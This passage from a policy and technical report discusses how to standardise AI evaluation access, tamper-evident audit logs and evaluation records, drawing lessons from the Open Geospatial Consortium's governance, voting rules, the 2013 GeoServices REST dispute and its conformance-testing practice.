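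Only the Commission, or experts acting for it, can use these powers. Other third-party evaluators still have to negotiate access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer. Other groups are working on more general access terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation to write open specifications and criteria for assessing AI systems, a remit that would cover an evaluation interface. OpenAI helped to found it (OpenAI, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*).

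### Whose log is it?

Under the EU regulation, the Commission may also require a developer to turn off any logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This conflicts with Charnock and colleagues, who recommend audit trails to protect developers. Both positions make sense, because a log of the prompts would show the developer any held-back test questions, but without a log the developer can't investigate a leak.

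A standard could split the log so that the evaluator keeps the prompts and outputs, and the developer keeps only the account, time, request identifier and amount of data. If a dispute arose, they could match their entries by identifier. The Commission might object even to the developer's half, because the timing and volume of requests reveal something about a test, so that half would need to be optional.

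### The parts of a log entry

Each audit log entry needs an event, a timestamp, an actor and an identifier, and the log needs a retention rule.

- **Event:** what happened, such as a model call, a score or a correction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants labels that separate debugging runs from final ones. Without them, a reader can't tell a discarded trial from a final result that somebody disliked.
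- **Timestamp:** when it happened, with the time zone. Clocks on two machines can differ by a few seconds, so an answer may appear to come before its question. A sequence number avoids this.
- **Actor:** the person, program or model that acted. An account name is not enough if both a researcher and an AI agent use the account.
- **Identifier:** a code that links an entry to a run, a test item or the developer's record of the same request.
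- **Retention:** how long the log must survive, and who keeps it. The period should outlast any right to challenge the result.

Retaining logs can conflict with privacy or secrecy, for instance if a prompt contains personal data. If the log holds only a hash of the prompt and the text is stored elsewhere, someone can later delete the text without changing the log entry.

### Three entries and one alteration

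An ordinary log file is easy to edit. A hash chain makes edits visible by computing each entry's hash from the entry itself and from the hash before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cover every character of an entry. The example below uses a toy formula that a reader can check with a calculator:

new hash = remainder of (31 × previous hash + entry number) ÷ 997

The entry number is the time, written as four digits, plus the quantity in the event. The chain starts from zero.

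| Entry | Time | Event | Entry number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Evaluator starts a test with 200 questions | 1,200 | 203 |
| 2 | 10:40 | Harness records 83 correct answers | 1,123 | 437 |
| 3 | 11:05 | Evaluator sends 1 report to the developer | 1,106 | 695 |

For entry 2, 31 × 203 + 1,123 is 7,416, which leaves a remainder of 437 after division by 997.

Suppose someone changes 83 correct answers to 93. The entry number becomes 1,133 and the formula gives 447, but the log still shows 437, so the check fails at entry 2. If the forger also replaced 437 with 447, entry 3 would need a hash of 8 instead of 695, and the check would fail there.

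The forger could also replace 695 with 8, which would make the chain consistent again. To guard against this, the evaluator signs the last hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An outsider who rewrites the chain can't produce a valid signature for the new last hash.

An insider who holds the key can still sign an altered log. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the evaluator should give the signed final hash, 695, to the developer or another party as soon as the test ends. An altered log that ends in 8 won't match it. The deposited hash also exposes the deletion of entry 3, which leaves a valid two-entry chain that ends in 437 instead of 695. But if the harness wrote the false value 93 in the first place, every check will pass.

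The toy formula has only 997 possible results, so a forger could easily find another entry with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

Existing tools cover some of this. The Linux Foundation hosts TRACE, an open specification for verifiable evidence of how an AI workload ran. It builds on several earlier standards, including SCITT, a design for recording signed statements in a register that only allows additions. TRACE had almost 135,000 downloads from the main Python package site in its first ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this is weak evidence of how many organisations use it.

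### Four candidates to build on

No candidate covers both the evaluation interface and the audit log.

| Candidate | What it fixes | What it leaves to the implementer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | Names for details of model calls, tool calls and token counts | How long to keep data, who can read it and how to detect changes |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Common logging capabilities and a model of the information to log | Probably much of the choice of events, which depends on the system's risks |
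| Article 12 of the EU AI Act | A legal duty to make high-risk systems record events automatically | File format, field names and protection against tampering |
| Model Context Protocol | Messages between an AI application and its tools | The model's settings, the log's format and how long to keep it |

OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, an entry with a start and an end. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that a span's name combine the operation with the requested model. Version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, according to Greptime, so a tool could link a score to the call that produced it.

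The field names are still changing. Version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", but by default existing software keeps sending whichever older version it already used, so an importer has to look for both names. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, that they still had "Development" status, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Operators also commonly keep only a sample of their spans to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow requests, but an audit log needs every span.

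ISO/IEC 24970 is the draft international standard on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* gives its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. Both support Article 12. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. A final draft normally changes little before publication, so the concepts in ISO/IEC 24970 are a safer basis than those in prEN 18229-1.

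Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A separate article requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months.

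The duty now starts later than planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law changed the schedule for the chapter that contains Article 12. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Article 12 concerns systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants. It doesn't require an evaluator to log a test of a general-purpose model, though a developer could use the same logging software for both.

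The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which began at Anthropic, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for adding the protocol to a product, get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This wide adoption makes MCP attractive for recording what an agent did during a test.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the July 2026 revision of MCP, which removed sessions, so a log that grouped events by session now needs its own run identifier. If a connection breaks during a request, the client must resend the request under a new identifier. The log can then show one intended action twice, and the tool may actually have run twice. The maintainers also deprecated MCP's own logging feature and recommended OpenTelemetry or a plain error stream instead. They deprecated Sampling, which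 let a tool request text from the application's model, and told implementers to use model developers' APIs directly. MCP is therefore a poor candidate for the evaluation interface itself.

### The protocol that already has conformance tests

MCP is nevertheless the closest of the four to OGC's way of working. The July revision was the first to require conformance tests for protocol changes, according to Carleton (2026), who maintains the protocol at Anthropic. Before a change to observable behaviour becomes final, its sponsor must ensure that every "must" and "should" has either a test or a documented reason for not having one. MCP also treats the written text as authoritative, so if a test conflicts with it, the test is wrong.

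Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets a pass rate of 100% for the top tier and 80% for the second. The maintainers can demote a top-tier SDK if any test fails for four straight weeks. Disputed, pending and experimental tests don't count, so an SDK can score 100% with part of the protocol unchecked. The tiers apply to SDKs, and a product built with a top-tier SDK can still misuse it. Carleton announced hosted tests for deployed clients and servers in September. Those tests are closer to OGC's.

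Under MCP, clients and servers "should" identify themselves in their messages, but the test suite only issues a warning when they don't. This matters for audit logs because a fully conformant product can leave out the name of the software that acted. An evaluation standard built on MCP would have to make this recommendation a requirement.

### What is stable enough to standardise

The sequence number, the hash chain and the parts of a log entry are ready to specify now, because they don't depend on how developers build models or agents. Most of the interface table is ready too, since developers already have the information and need only agree to disclose it.

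A standard that copied OpenTelemetry's current field names could be out of date within months. A safer standard would define a small set of its own fields and publish a translation for each dated version of OpenTelemetry. References to MCP should also give a date. Its maintainers promise at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so the old logging feature could disappear as early as late July 2027, four months before Article 12 first applies.

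Access to a model's internals is much less settled. Evaluators are still working out which internal signals indicate that a model recognises a test, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards for appropriate access to change. An early standard could require evaluators to declare what internal access they had, and a later version could specify how to provide that access.

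## Drafting one standard among competitors

Developers and evaluators want different things from a shared record or audit log, so they would need drafting rules that no single party controls. OGC's rules are in its policy for the Technical Committee, to which every member belongs. The May 2023 version covers the process from first proposal to final vote.

### From proposal to working group

At least three member organisations, including at least one with a vote in the Technical Committee, must back a proposal for a new standard. They write a charter that sets out the scope, business value and timeline. The public can then comment for three weeks according to the main text of OGC's policy, or 30 days according to its checklist. The Technical Committee votes on the charter for 45 days, and the Executive Planning Committee, a smaller body of higher-paying members, must approve the result before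 a Standards Working Group can start work.

Any member can join the group, but its representative must first opt in on a page that states the group's intellectual property terms. For the first 30 days, newcomers can take part but not vote, and they can leave without declaring any patents. After that they can ask for voting rights. The group needs half of its active voting members for a quorum and decides by simple majority. Members who miss two consecutive meetings with votes, or two consecutive email votes, lose their voting rights until they return. This rule stops absentees from preventing a quorum, but it favours organisations that can pay someone to attend.

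OGC groups make most decisions without counting votes. The chair looks for rough consensus, which means that the group has addressed every issue but hasn't necessarily given each objector what they wanted. Parsons's *Any Objection to Unanimous Consent?* takes its title from a question often heard in OGC meetings, and if nobody objects, the motion passes.

### Review and the adoption vote

The OGC Architecture Board, whose members represent themselves rather than their employers, checks that the finished draft fits OGC's other standards and follows its rules for dividing a standard into modules. The public then has at least 30 days to comment. The working group must record its decision on each comment and report it to the person who commented.

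The Technical Committee's adoption vote normally lasts 45 days, with one vote for each eligible organisation. A draft passes if it meets three conditions:

- at least a third of eligible organisations vote, counting abstentions
- at least 15% of eligible organisations vote yes
- there are at least twice as many yes votes as no votes.

Parsons describes adoption as a majority vote, but the policy requires more than a simple majority. With 120 eligible organisations, a draft with 60 votes in favour and 31 against would fail. A draft with 18 in favour, 9 against and 13 abstentions would pass, so a small group can adopt a standard if most of the others abstain or do not vote.

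Anyone who votes no must explain why, and the working group must answer all comments in writing within 30 days. Even a draft that passes can't advance until the group has addressed every no vote. A draft that fails goes back to the Architecture Board. If too few organisations vote, the committee can repeat the ballot once. Members can see how each organisation voted, but the public sees only the result.

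The Executive Planning Committee makes the final decision, and it doesn't always follow the Technical Committee's recommendation. In 2007 the Technical Committee recommended a single data model for catalogues of map data. The planning committee made that model the preferred one but kept others valid.

If the planning committee votes by email, which takes 14 days, the fixed periods for a charter and a standard add up to almost six months, not counting drafting and architecture review.

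### Two tracks and two stages

Most standards that OGC members write themselves follow the Full Standard track, which has two stages. Members can first approve a Draft Standard before anyone has implemented it. To turn it into a Standard, the working group must normally document three implementations and then repeat the public comment period and the votes, which takes at least another three months.

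The Community Standard track is for specifications developed outside OGC that are already widely used. It requires no working group, and the owners can keep or share the intellectual property. Once a specification enters the approval process, OGC members can correct errors but can't otherwise change its requirements. Neither track requires a compliance test for adoption.

Every Eval Ever could in principle use a track like this, because it already has a large collection of records. But OGC's evidence rule for data formats would be too weak for evaluation records. The rule requires data sets with representative content, but not proof that a second program read them correctly. The two Entity-Matching files with mismatched question numbers could have met that requirement. An AI standard should also require two independently built importers to match the same items.

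### Patents and antitrust law

A company could help write a standard, vote for it and then demand a fee from everyone who implements it. OGC's *Antitrust Compliance* (2001), a memo from its board to members, cites Dell as a warning. Dell had repeatedly certified to a standards body that a proposed specification would not infringe its intellectual property. After voting for the specification, Dell announced that products implementing it would infringe one of its patents. The US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned Dell.

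OGC requires each new working group to produce standards on reasonable, non-discriminatory and royalty-free terms. The policy covers "necessary claims", the parts of a patent that anyone implementing the standard would have to infringe. It would cover a patent on the only way to make a standard map request, for example, but it excludes general technology such as chips, compilers and operating systems. Contributors keep their patents, and OGC owns the copyright in the finished standard.

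Members supported royalty-free terms so that any buyer, company, government agency or open-source developer could use the specifications (Cover Pages, 2003). According to OGC's *Intellectual Property Rights*, the latest amendments came in a policy that took effect in February 2022.

Antitrust law limits what rivals can safely discuss when they meet to draft a standard. OGC's memo tells members never to discuss prices or discounts. The law prohibits only agreements, but a court may infer one from contacts between competitors followed by similar behaviour. The memo also warns against dividing up markets and collectively refusing to deal with a supplier. OGC's lawyers must have a chance to review any proposed rule that might disadvantage non-members.

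AI developers could safely discuss how a record should state an evaluator's token budget. They should not discuss how much they pay evaluators, because under the memo, agreeing on a range of purchase prices counts as price-fixing. Agreeing to stop hiring an evaluator whose findings they disliked could be a boycott. Even a joint promise to release no model without a certified evaluation would need legal advice, since competitors are not allowed to agree to limit supply artificially.

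### What each level of membership buys

OGC's fees depend on an organisation's type and size. The table gives examples from an OGC price list that predates the 2026 launch of individual membership. OGC's *Commercial Membership* still lists the same levels but refers readers to a calculator for the fees, so the amounts may have changed.

| Level | Main rights added | Large company | National government | Small non-profit |
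|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Join working groups | $5,000 | $4,500 | $1,116 |
| Catalyst | Propose working groups, vote in the Technical Committee | $12,000 | $10,800 | $6,936 |
| Principal | Vote in the planning committee and for the board | $65,000 | $65,000 | $44,614 |
| Strategic | Sit on an advisory committee, direct part of the dues to chosen projects | $255,000 | $255,000 | $185,321 |

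A large company pays 51 times as much for Strategic membership as for Explorer membership, but a Strategic member still has only one vote in the Technical Committee. Its advantage is a second vote in the planning committee. In October 2026, only about 4% of members belonged to the two levels with that right. The Technical Committee also elects representatives to two planning committee seats.

Large businesses now pay less for the cheapest membership that includes an adoption vote. On an older OGC price list, voting membership cost them $27,000, more than twice the Catalyst fee.

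Small organisations can influence a draft for less than it costs to vote on its adoption. If an evaluator such as METR joined OGC and qualified as a small non-profit, it could work on the text for $1,116 a year. Voting on adoption would cost $6,936, and a say in final approval would cost $44,614. Staff time would probably cost more than the first two fees.

OGC launched individual membership at a meeting in Philadelphia in March 2026. It hopes to attract independent developers, consultants and students, particularly from Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. According to OGC's *Individual Membership Application*, individual members get access to working groups and one free meeting registration a year, but they get no discount on certification and are not eligible for project funding. The fee varies by country.

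OGC's *Individual Membership Agreement* (2023) offered independent consultants and certain other individuals membership without a Technical Committee vote for $1,500. Spatial Source's *OGC offers individual membership option* (2026) reported that OGC was admitting individuals for the first time, but the new scheme is better described as a wider and more visible version of the earlier one.

### Esri's interface and the 2013 revolt

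OGC's procedure was severely strained when Esri, a dominant vendor, proposed its own interface as a standard. Esri had published the interface, GeoServices REST, as an open specification in 2010. It lets web programs request maps and data from Esri's ArcGIS server. According to OGC, Esri approached it in early 2011 about making the interface an OGC standard. NV5 Geospatial Software's *OGC and the GeoServices REST Specification* recounts that the draft went out for public review in late 2012 and that the working group recommended it for approval in April 2013.

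Opposition grew quickly once members were due to vote. OSGeo's *Open Letter to OGC and voting members* (2013), hosted by a foundation for open-source mapping software, urged them to reject the draft, arguing that it would harm interoperability. About 135 people signed, according to iTnews' *Open source crusade blocks geospatial standard*. Geospatial World's *Has OGC Lost its Way?* describes a separate letter to the Technical Committee from concerned OGC members.

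The critics' main complaint was that the draft duplicated established standards. Steve (2013), in *"Geoservices REST API" story is being discussed on slashdot*, reproduces a message from Cameron Shorter, a leading critic. Shorter thought the working group could have fixed the draft's technical faults, but not the fact that it competed directly with those standards. He cited government purchasing guidelines in support.

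OGC's announcement had described the overlap as a benefit because it would give web developers "additional standards-based choices". According to iTnews' *Esri’s proposed standard still alive*, supporters also saw a dominant vendor embracing open standards, while opponents saw an attempt to lock in customers.

Supporters had a reasonable case, because many people used Esri's server and a standard would have given other vendors a specification that Esri could not change alone. But if two OGC standards do the same job, two suppliers can each meet a tender that asks for "an OGC standard" and still be unable to exchange data. For an organisation whose purpose is interoperability, that objection is stronger than the argument for offering a choice of standards. Esri would also have had a head start, because its product already used the interface.

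The two sides also disagreed about the procedure. Blake (2013), in *ESRI, please publicly share reasons for given for adopting the GeoServices REST*, quotes Craig Sandy of Esri Australia, who said that the time for open discussion had been before the vote and that nobody should blame Esri or OGC if others came late. Blake replied that a formal process "doesn't change the fishy smell". Sandy was right that the public had been able to comment, but many critics evidently did not notice the draft, or understand what its adoption would mean, until the vote was close.

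The working group answered the no votes in a document preserved in OGC's *GeoServices REST API* (2013). On 17 May the OSGeo board sent a collection of concerns to OGC and its voting members (OSGeo, *Geoservices REST API*, 2013). On 28 May the working group agreed without objection to ask for the draft to be withdrawn, and Reed told the Technical Committee the next day (*GeoServices REST API adoption vote*, 2013). The motion, reproduced in Shorter (2013), cited open questions about process, vendor advantage and duplication.

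So the members never voted the draft down. OGC told them that work on it would continue, but the interface did not become an OGC standard. It is unclear how much the open letter influenced Esri's decision. Daniel Morissette, another participant in the discussion Steve reproduces, thought it was probably not the only reason.

Today's rules might not prevent a repeat. A dominant vendor can usually find two other organisations to back a proposal, and the Community Standard track would protect the proposal's text from substantive changes. The Architecture Board could object to an overlap with existing standards. Otherwise, the main protection is still the members' vote.

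### Who could host an AI standard

No existing AI body combines all of OGC's features. The table compares the main candidates by their usual arrangements.

| Possible host | Who decides | Who pays | Evaluators' say |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalEval Coalition | Maintainers, by consensus or majority | Mostly contributors' employers, through staff time | Direct, as contributors |
| MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that runs AI benchmarks | Member organisations | Mainly member companies | Direct, if they join |
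| Frontier Model Forum | Member firms, all of them AI developers | Member firms | Consultation only |
| A Linux Foundation project | Depends on the charter, often a board of paying members and a technical committee of contributors | Mainly member companies | Depends on the charter |
| ISO/IEC and European committees | National standards bodies | National bodies, experts' employers and buyers of the standards | Through national delegations |
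| NIST | NIST, after public comment | US taxpayers | Comments and consultation |

The Frontier Model Forum could probably agree on a standard quickly, because only developers would have to accept it. But evaluators would then work under terms written by the companies they test. The forum would be more useful for working out which information all developers can supply.

MLCommons is closer to OGC. Chipmakers compete on its MLPerf speed tests under rules they helped write, so its staff know how to manage rivals. However, MLCommons also runs its own safety benchmark, AILuminate. It would have to separate that work from the standard, or other benchmark creators could reasonably complain that a competitor was writing the rules.

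ISO/IEC and the European committees give countries a formal voice, which suits a standard that regulators will use, but a small evaluator would first have to join a national delegation and persuade it. NIST charges no dues and can bring both sides together, but evaluators outside the US might not want one government to make the final decision.

A Linux Foundation project looks like the best legal home for a first version, with the EvalEval Coalition supplying much of the draft. The Linux Foundation has ready-made patent terms for specifications, and a project's charter can reserve board seats for evaluators. If the charter only sold seats, developers would dominate the board. The Appia Foundation already has a suitable remit, so it is worth checking how its charter allocates seats.

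### Votes that don't drown out one side

OGC's rule of one vote per organisation would not by itself protect either developers or evaluators. If an AI body with 60 eligible organisations copied OGC's thresholds, twenty would have to vote, with at least nine in favour. If nine evaluators voted yes, four developers voted no and seven universities abstained, the standard would pass despite opposition from every developer that voted, and those developers could then decline to implement it. If instead nine developers voted yes and four evaluators voted no, developers could adopt an interface that every voting evaluator considered inadequate.

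One remedy would be to require separate majorities of developers and evaluators, in addition to the overall threshold. Each side would then have a veto, which could slow progress, so the rule should apply to new requirements but not to routine corrections. The body would also need to define "evaluator", because otherwise a developer could fund several friendly organisations and enrol them as evaluators.

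Attendance rules need similar care. A developer with a standards department can send someone to every meeting, while an evaluator with a staff of ten may miss a month of meetings to test a new model. Under OGC's rule, the evaluator would lose its voting rights after missing two votes, just when its experience was most relevant. OGC does let absent members appoint a proxy, and an AI body should keep that option.

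### What rivals can put on the table

Developers lose almost nothing by agreeing on field names, units, date formats, error codes and identifiers for public models, benchmarks and harnesses.

Developers would guard system prompts, the details of safeguards and anything about unreleased models. A standard can still include fields for them. For instance, a developer could label its safeguard setups A and B and explain the labels only to the evaluator. Other readers would know that two scores came from different setups, but not how the setups differed. The developer could also give an unreleased model a random identifier and link it to the public name at launch.

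Drafting a shared standard can reveal a developer's plans to its rivals. If a developer proposes a field for the number of agents working in parallel, rivals may guess what its next product does. OGC bans proprietary and confidential material from submissions, and an AI working group could add a rule that all examples use invented models. Developers would still have to choose between proposing a field early, which hints at their plans, and waiting until launch, which leaves the field out of the first evaluations.

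Six months of fixed waiting periods would also be awkward in a field where developers release new models every few months. But OGC also lets a standard refer to a register, which the responsible group can update without another Technical Committee vote if its content is only informative. An AI standard could itself require every record to name its metric and harness, and keep the growing list of names in a register.

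### When one tool becomes the standard by default

Inspect could become the standard without a vote if enough evaluators follow Apollo Research in adopting it. A formal proposal to adopt Inspect's log format would resemble the GeoServices case, because it would make one organisation's existing design a requirement for everyone.

The commercial objection would be weaker because UK AISI doesn't sell Inspect, and anyone can read and modify the code. But UK AISI would still have a head start, and each change to its software could force other harness makers to follow. Evaluators who use HELM or lm-eval-harness would have to describe their runs in terms designed for Inspect. A government institute can also change its priorities, and users would then depend on a format it no longer maintained.

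Ignoring Inspect and inventing everything again would also be a mistake. The working group could adopt the parts of Inspect's format that other harnesses can also produce, while keeping control of the definitions. Before final approval, it should ask for exporters from at least three harnesses with different maintainers. Three products built on Inspect would not be enough, because they could share the same hidden assumptions.

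The group should also check for overlap with existing formats before it starts drafting. If separate bodies standardised Every Eval Ever's score fields and OpenTelemetry's event for evaluation results without defining a translation between them, evaluators could each conform to a standard and still be unable to compare their results. A charter could require the drafters to name every existing format that overlaps with the planned standard and explain whether they will reuse, translate or replace it.

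## Writing requirements and the tests that check them

After a working group agrees on what a record should contain, it has to word each decision so that two testers would reach the same verdict on the same product. OGC sets the rules for this in the ModSpec, its standard for writing standards. Members approved the first version in 2009, and *The ModSpec Model* (version 1.1, document 08-131r7) is the first revision. Every new OGC standard or major revision must follow the ModSpec unless members vote for an exception, normally by a two-thirds majority.

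### Twenty-eight rules for writing a standard

The ModSpec has 28 requirements. Requirements use the verb "shall", recommendations use "should", and permissions use "may". Only requirements have tests. Each requirement and its test have their own identifiers, such as /req/core/root-success and /conf/core/root-success. A product that fails one part of a requirement fails the whole requirement.

Requirement identifiers are more reliable than test numbers, which change when drafters add or remove tests. The developers of QGIS, a free GIS package, run OGC's tests on its map server. One of their reports labels a test of date filters "Abstract Test 14", but that test is number 22 in version 1.0.1 of the standard. The requirement's identifier is the same in both.

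Every requirement belongs to exactly one requirements class, and every requirements class has one conformance class that tests all its requirements. No test in a conformance class can be optional, so all products that pass have met the same requirements. A conditional requirement, such as "if the product does this, it must do it this way", therefore needs a class of its own. Some classes have a parameter, such as the data format a server uses, and the certificate must include the parameter's value.

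One class is the core, which should be as simple as possible, and all the others depend on it. A class can add to the classes it depends on but can't redefine them. Each class applies to only one kind of product, so if servers and clients must both follow a rule, drafters can repeat it word for word in two classes. When the program requested Sweden and received the Arabian Sea, only a test of client software would have caught the error.

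A standard must also allow extensions. It can require a server to accept GML, an XML format for geographic data, but it can't forbid the server from accepting other suitable formats.

People check all of these rules by reading the document, and readers miss errors. Under Requirement 15, each conformance class must test all the requirements in its requirements class, but the ModSpec has no test for Requirement 15 itself. The test listed where that one should be cites an identifier that doesn't match any requirement. A short script could have found the gap by comparing the requirements' identifiers with those cited in the tests, and an AI working group could run a similar script on every draft.

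### Does every requirement need a test?

While OGC was revising the ModSpec, *Allow omission of conformance class / conformance tests* (ronaldtse, 2024) proposed letting other standards bodies drop the pairing of requirements and tests. It argued that many authors just rephrase the requirement and call it a test, which helps nobody. ISO/IEC 27001, an information security management standard, contains only requirements, and certification bodies write their own audit manuals for it.

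A requirement that a file's root element contain a name is easy to test. ISO 9001's requirement that a company's quality policy be "available and be maintained as documented information" is much harder to test, and certification bodies interpret that wording differently.

Charles Heazel, an editor of the ModSpec, replied that he always finds errors in the requirements when he writes the abstract tests. Programmers who weren't at the meetings can also learn from the tests what the drafters meant. He cited GeoTIFF 1.1, a standard for map images, as a case where an outside developer could write a valid executable test suite from the abstract tests. Version 1.1 of the ModSpec kept the pairing of requirements and abstract tests.

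Heazel's argument is stronger for file formats and software, but some of what AI evaluators want to standardise looks more like the quality policy. Software can check that a record states the temperature. If a standard required evaluators to "document and justify" their choice of safeguards, software could check that the field contained text, but a person would have to judge whether the justification was any good. Drafters should put rules that software can check in a conformance class and leave rules that need human judgement to auditors.

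Examples in a standard can also mislead people, although they are never binding under the ModSpec. In *OGC API Features and enclosure links*, a discussion on an OSGeo forum, a user of the map server GeoServer noticed that it returned a full dataset when a request gave no limit on the number of results. The standard seemed to set a default of ten. Someone replied that the ten was only an example, and that a permission in the standard lets servers change it.

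### From a requirement to the code that checks it

OGC API - Features is one of the newer standards that OGC wrote to replace its early web services. A program can use it to request individual features, such as buildings or roads, from a server. OGC published version 1.0 in October 2019 (OGC, 2019).

The program starts at the server's landing page, a short document with links to everything else. Requirement 2 of version 1.0.1 has two parts. A successful request for the landing page must return status code 200, the web's usual code for success. The page must also follow a given schema and include at least three links, each with a label that tells software what it leads to:

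- the API definition, labelled "service-desc" or "service-doc"
- the list of conformance classes that the server claims to meet, labelled "conformance"
- the collections of data, labelled "data".

| Stage | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | /req/core/root-success | The status code, the schema and the three links |
| Abstract test | /conf/core/root-success | The page's structure and links, in every format the server supports |
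| Code | LandingPage.landingPageValidation | The labels of the links on the page |

The last row is a method in a Java program, and one of its error messages shows roughly how it works. In a run recorded by QGIS, the method collected the labels from the landing page and compared them with the expected labels, "service", "conformance" and "data". The page had "data", "conformance", "service-desc" and two others, so the test failed.

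The server had used the label that appears in version 1.0.1, so the code was apparently out of date. A QGIS report whose references match the published standard lists the same requirement as passed. The main practical benefit of identifiers is that a developer who sees a failure can find the exact sentence in the standard and work out whether the product or the test is wrong.

The executable test suite for OGC API - Features covers fewer formats than the standard allows. The standard doesn't make any data format mandatory, and its abstract test applies to every format a server offers, with manual inspection for some of them. But according to OGC, the executable suite needs the landing page in JSON and the features in GeoJSON, a JSON format for geographic data. A server that offers only GML can conform to the core of the standard but be unable to pass the suite.

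### Running a suite with the TEAM Engine

The TEAM Engine (Test, Evaluation, And Measurement) runs OGC's executable test suites. OSGeo's *TEAM Engine* describes it as the official harness of OGC's compliance testing program. OGC uses its own installation to certify products, but the software is open source, so a vendor can also run it privately and fix faults before applying for certification.

To test a live service, the tester logs in through a web browser, picks a standard and enters the address of the service's landing page. The engine then sends requests as an ordinary client would and checks the responses, without inspecting the server's code. The early steps fetch the API definition and the list of collections, which later tests use.

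A suite's definition file groups the tests by conformance class, and the engine normally runs them in the order they appear. If a product fails a basic class, the engine may skip the tests that build on it because, as OGC explains, there is already evidence that the product doesn't conform. Suites can also share tests. The Web Feature Service 2.0 suite includes two conformance classes from the GML suite because the service delivers its data in GML.

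The engine also has suites for file formats such as GML and KML, which check the contents of a file because there is no server to query. A pass is direct evidence about that file but only indirect evidence about the program that wrote it, which might write the next file incorrectly. The ModSpec makes the same distinction for services, where checking that a server's output is valid XML doesn't directly test the server.

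Some suites need a description of the service as well as the service itself. *WFS 2.0 (ISO 19142:2010) Conformance Test Suite 1.43 API* notes that this description can come from another source as long as it describes the service under test.

For OGC API - Features, vendors supply the test data by pointing the suite at their own collections, at least one of which must contain features. This is convenient, but it leaves the suite without a set of correct answers to compare the results against. If the suite requests the buildings in an area, it can check that every building returned lies inside that area, but to detect a missing one it would have to work out from the vendor's data which buildings should have been returned.

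The suite also reserves the collection name "dUmmYColLection", which no server under test may use, presumably so that it can request a collection that certainly doesn't exist and check the error.

The suite also limits its checks on large datasets. It follows links to further pages of results at most three times, and it skips its check on the number of matching features for any collection with more than 10,000 features. According to OGC's changelog, developers added limits to prevent long runs and out-of-memory errors. The documentation gives the default number of collections tested as 20 in one place and 3 in another. Under either default, a vendor with 50 collections could pass with most of them untested, so a reader of the result would want to know the setting.

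OGC names version 1.0 of the standard as the basis for version 1.9 of the suite, although version 1.0.1 of the standard exists. A certificate should therefore state the versions of the product, the standard and the suite.

### Reading the report

The engine can produce a report in HTML for people and in EARL, a machine-readable format for test results. Each test passes, fails or is skipped.

A skipped test doesn't show whether the product meets the requirement. In one run by QGIS, the suite skipped the date test because it had no API definition. One fault near the start can cause a long string of skips, and an entry in OGC's changelog concerns how to find the root cause. According to another entry, the coordinate system tests should fail if the suite has skipped the key ones.

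Even an overall pass can be hard to interpret. A test summary from QGIS has the overall result "Passed", but under the heading for the "limit" parameter it lists only five set-up steps and no test that sends a request with a limit. The page doesn't show whether the limit tests ran, because QGIS's own software condensed the summary from the engine's output and may have left them out. A report on an AI evaluation tool should list every requirement in the class by its identifier, including those the suite did not test.

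### Echo processes and untested classes

OGC API - Processes is a standard for asking a server to run a computation, such as a flood model, and collecting the result. A test suite can't contain the correct output for every vendor's flood model. According to OGC, the vendor has to name an echo process, a simple computation that returns its input. The suite can then compare the output with the input it sent.

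The echo process also helps test error handling. One requirement covers what happens when a client requests a result before it is ready. To test this, the suite adds a "pause" field with a value of 5 to its request, so that it can request the result before the process finishes.

Some tests need a process that accepts plain text. If the server doesn't offer one, those tests fail instead of being skipped, so the vendor has to set one up before testing. A test suite should list such preconditions, as this one does, or a vendor could spend days looking for a fault that isn't there.

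The suite covers six classes: the core, the process description, JSON, HTML, OpenAPI 3.0 and the job list. It doesn't test the standard's other classes, which include one for cancelling a job and one for notifying a client when a job finishes, so passing the suite is no evidence that a server supports them. A test with an echo process also can't show that the server's real flood model is any good.

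Sometimes a whole standard lacks executable tests. GeoServer's *OGC API* reports that GeoServer passes the tests for the first two parts of OGC API - Features. GeoServer also supports Part 3, on filtering, and its accompanying query language, but the page marks both as having no tests yet. An abstract test suite takes some time to draft, but someone has to program an executable one and then maintain it.

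### An invented standard for 83 correct answers

The example in the rest of this section is an illustration. No such standard for AI evaluation records exists.

Suppose an evaluator runs a 100-item test and the model answers 83 items correctly, as in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's example. The working group has defined three requirements classes. The third column shows what a tester should find if the exporter works properly.

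| Class | Requirement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Core result | /req/core/score: write accuracy as a fraction | 0.83 |
| Core result | /req/core/count: write the number of scored items | 100 |
| Core result | /req/core/scale: write the lowest and highest possible scores and the direction | 0, 1, higher is better |
| Core result | /req/core/interval: write a 95% interval and name the method | 0.7445 to 0.8911, Wilson |
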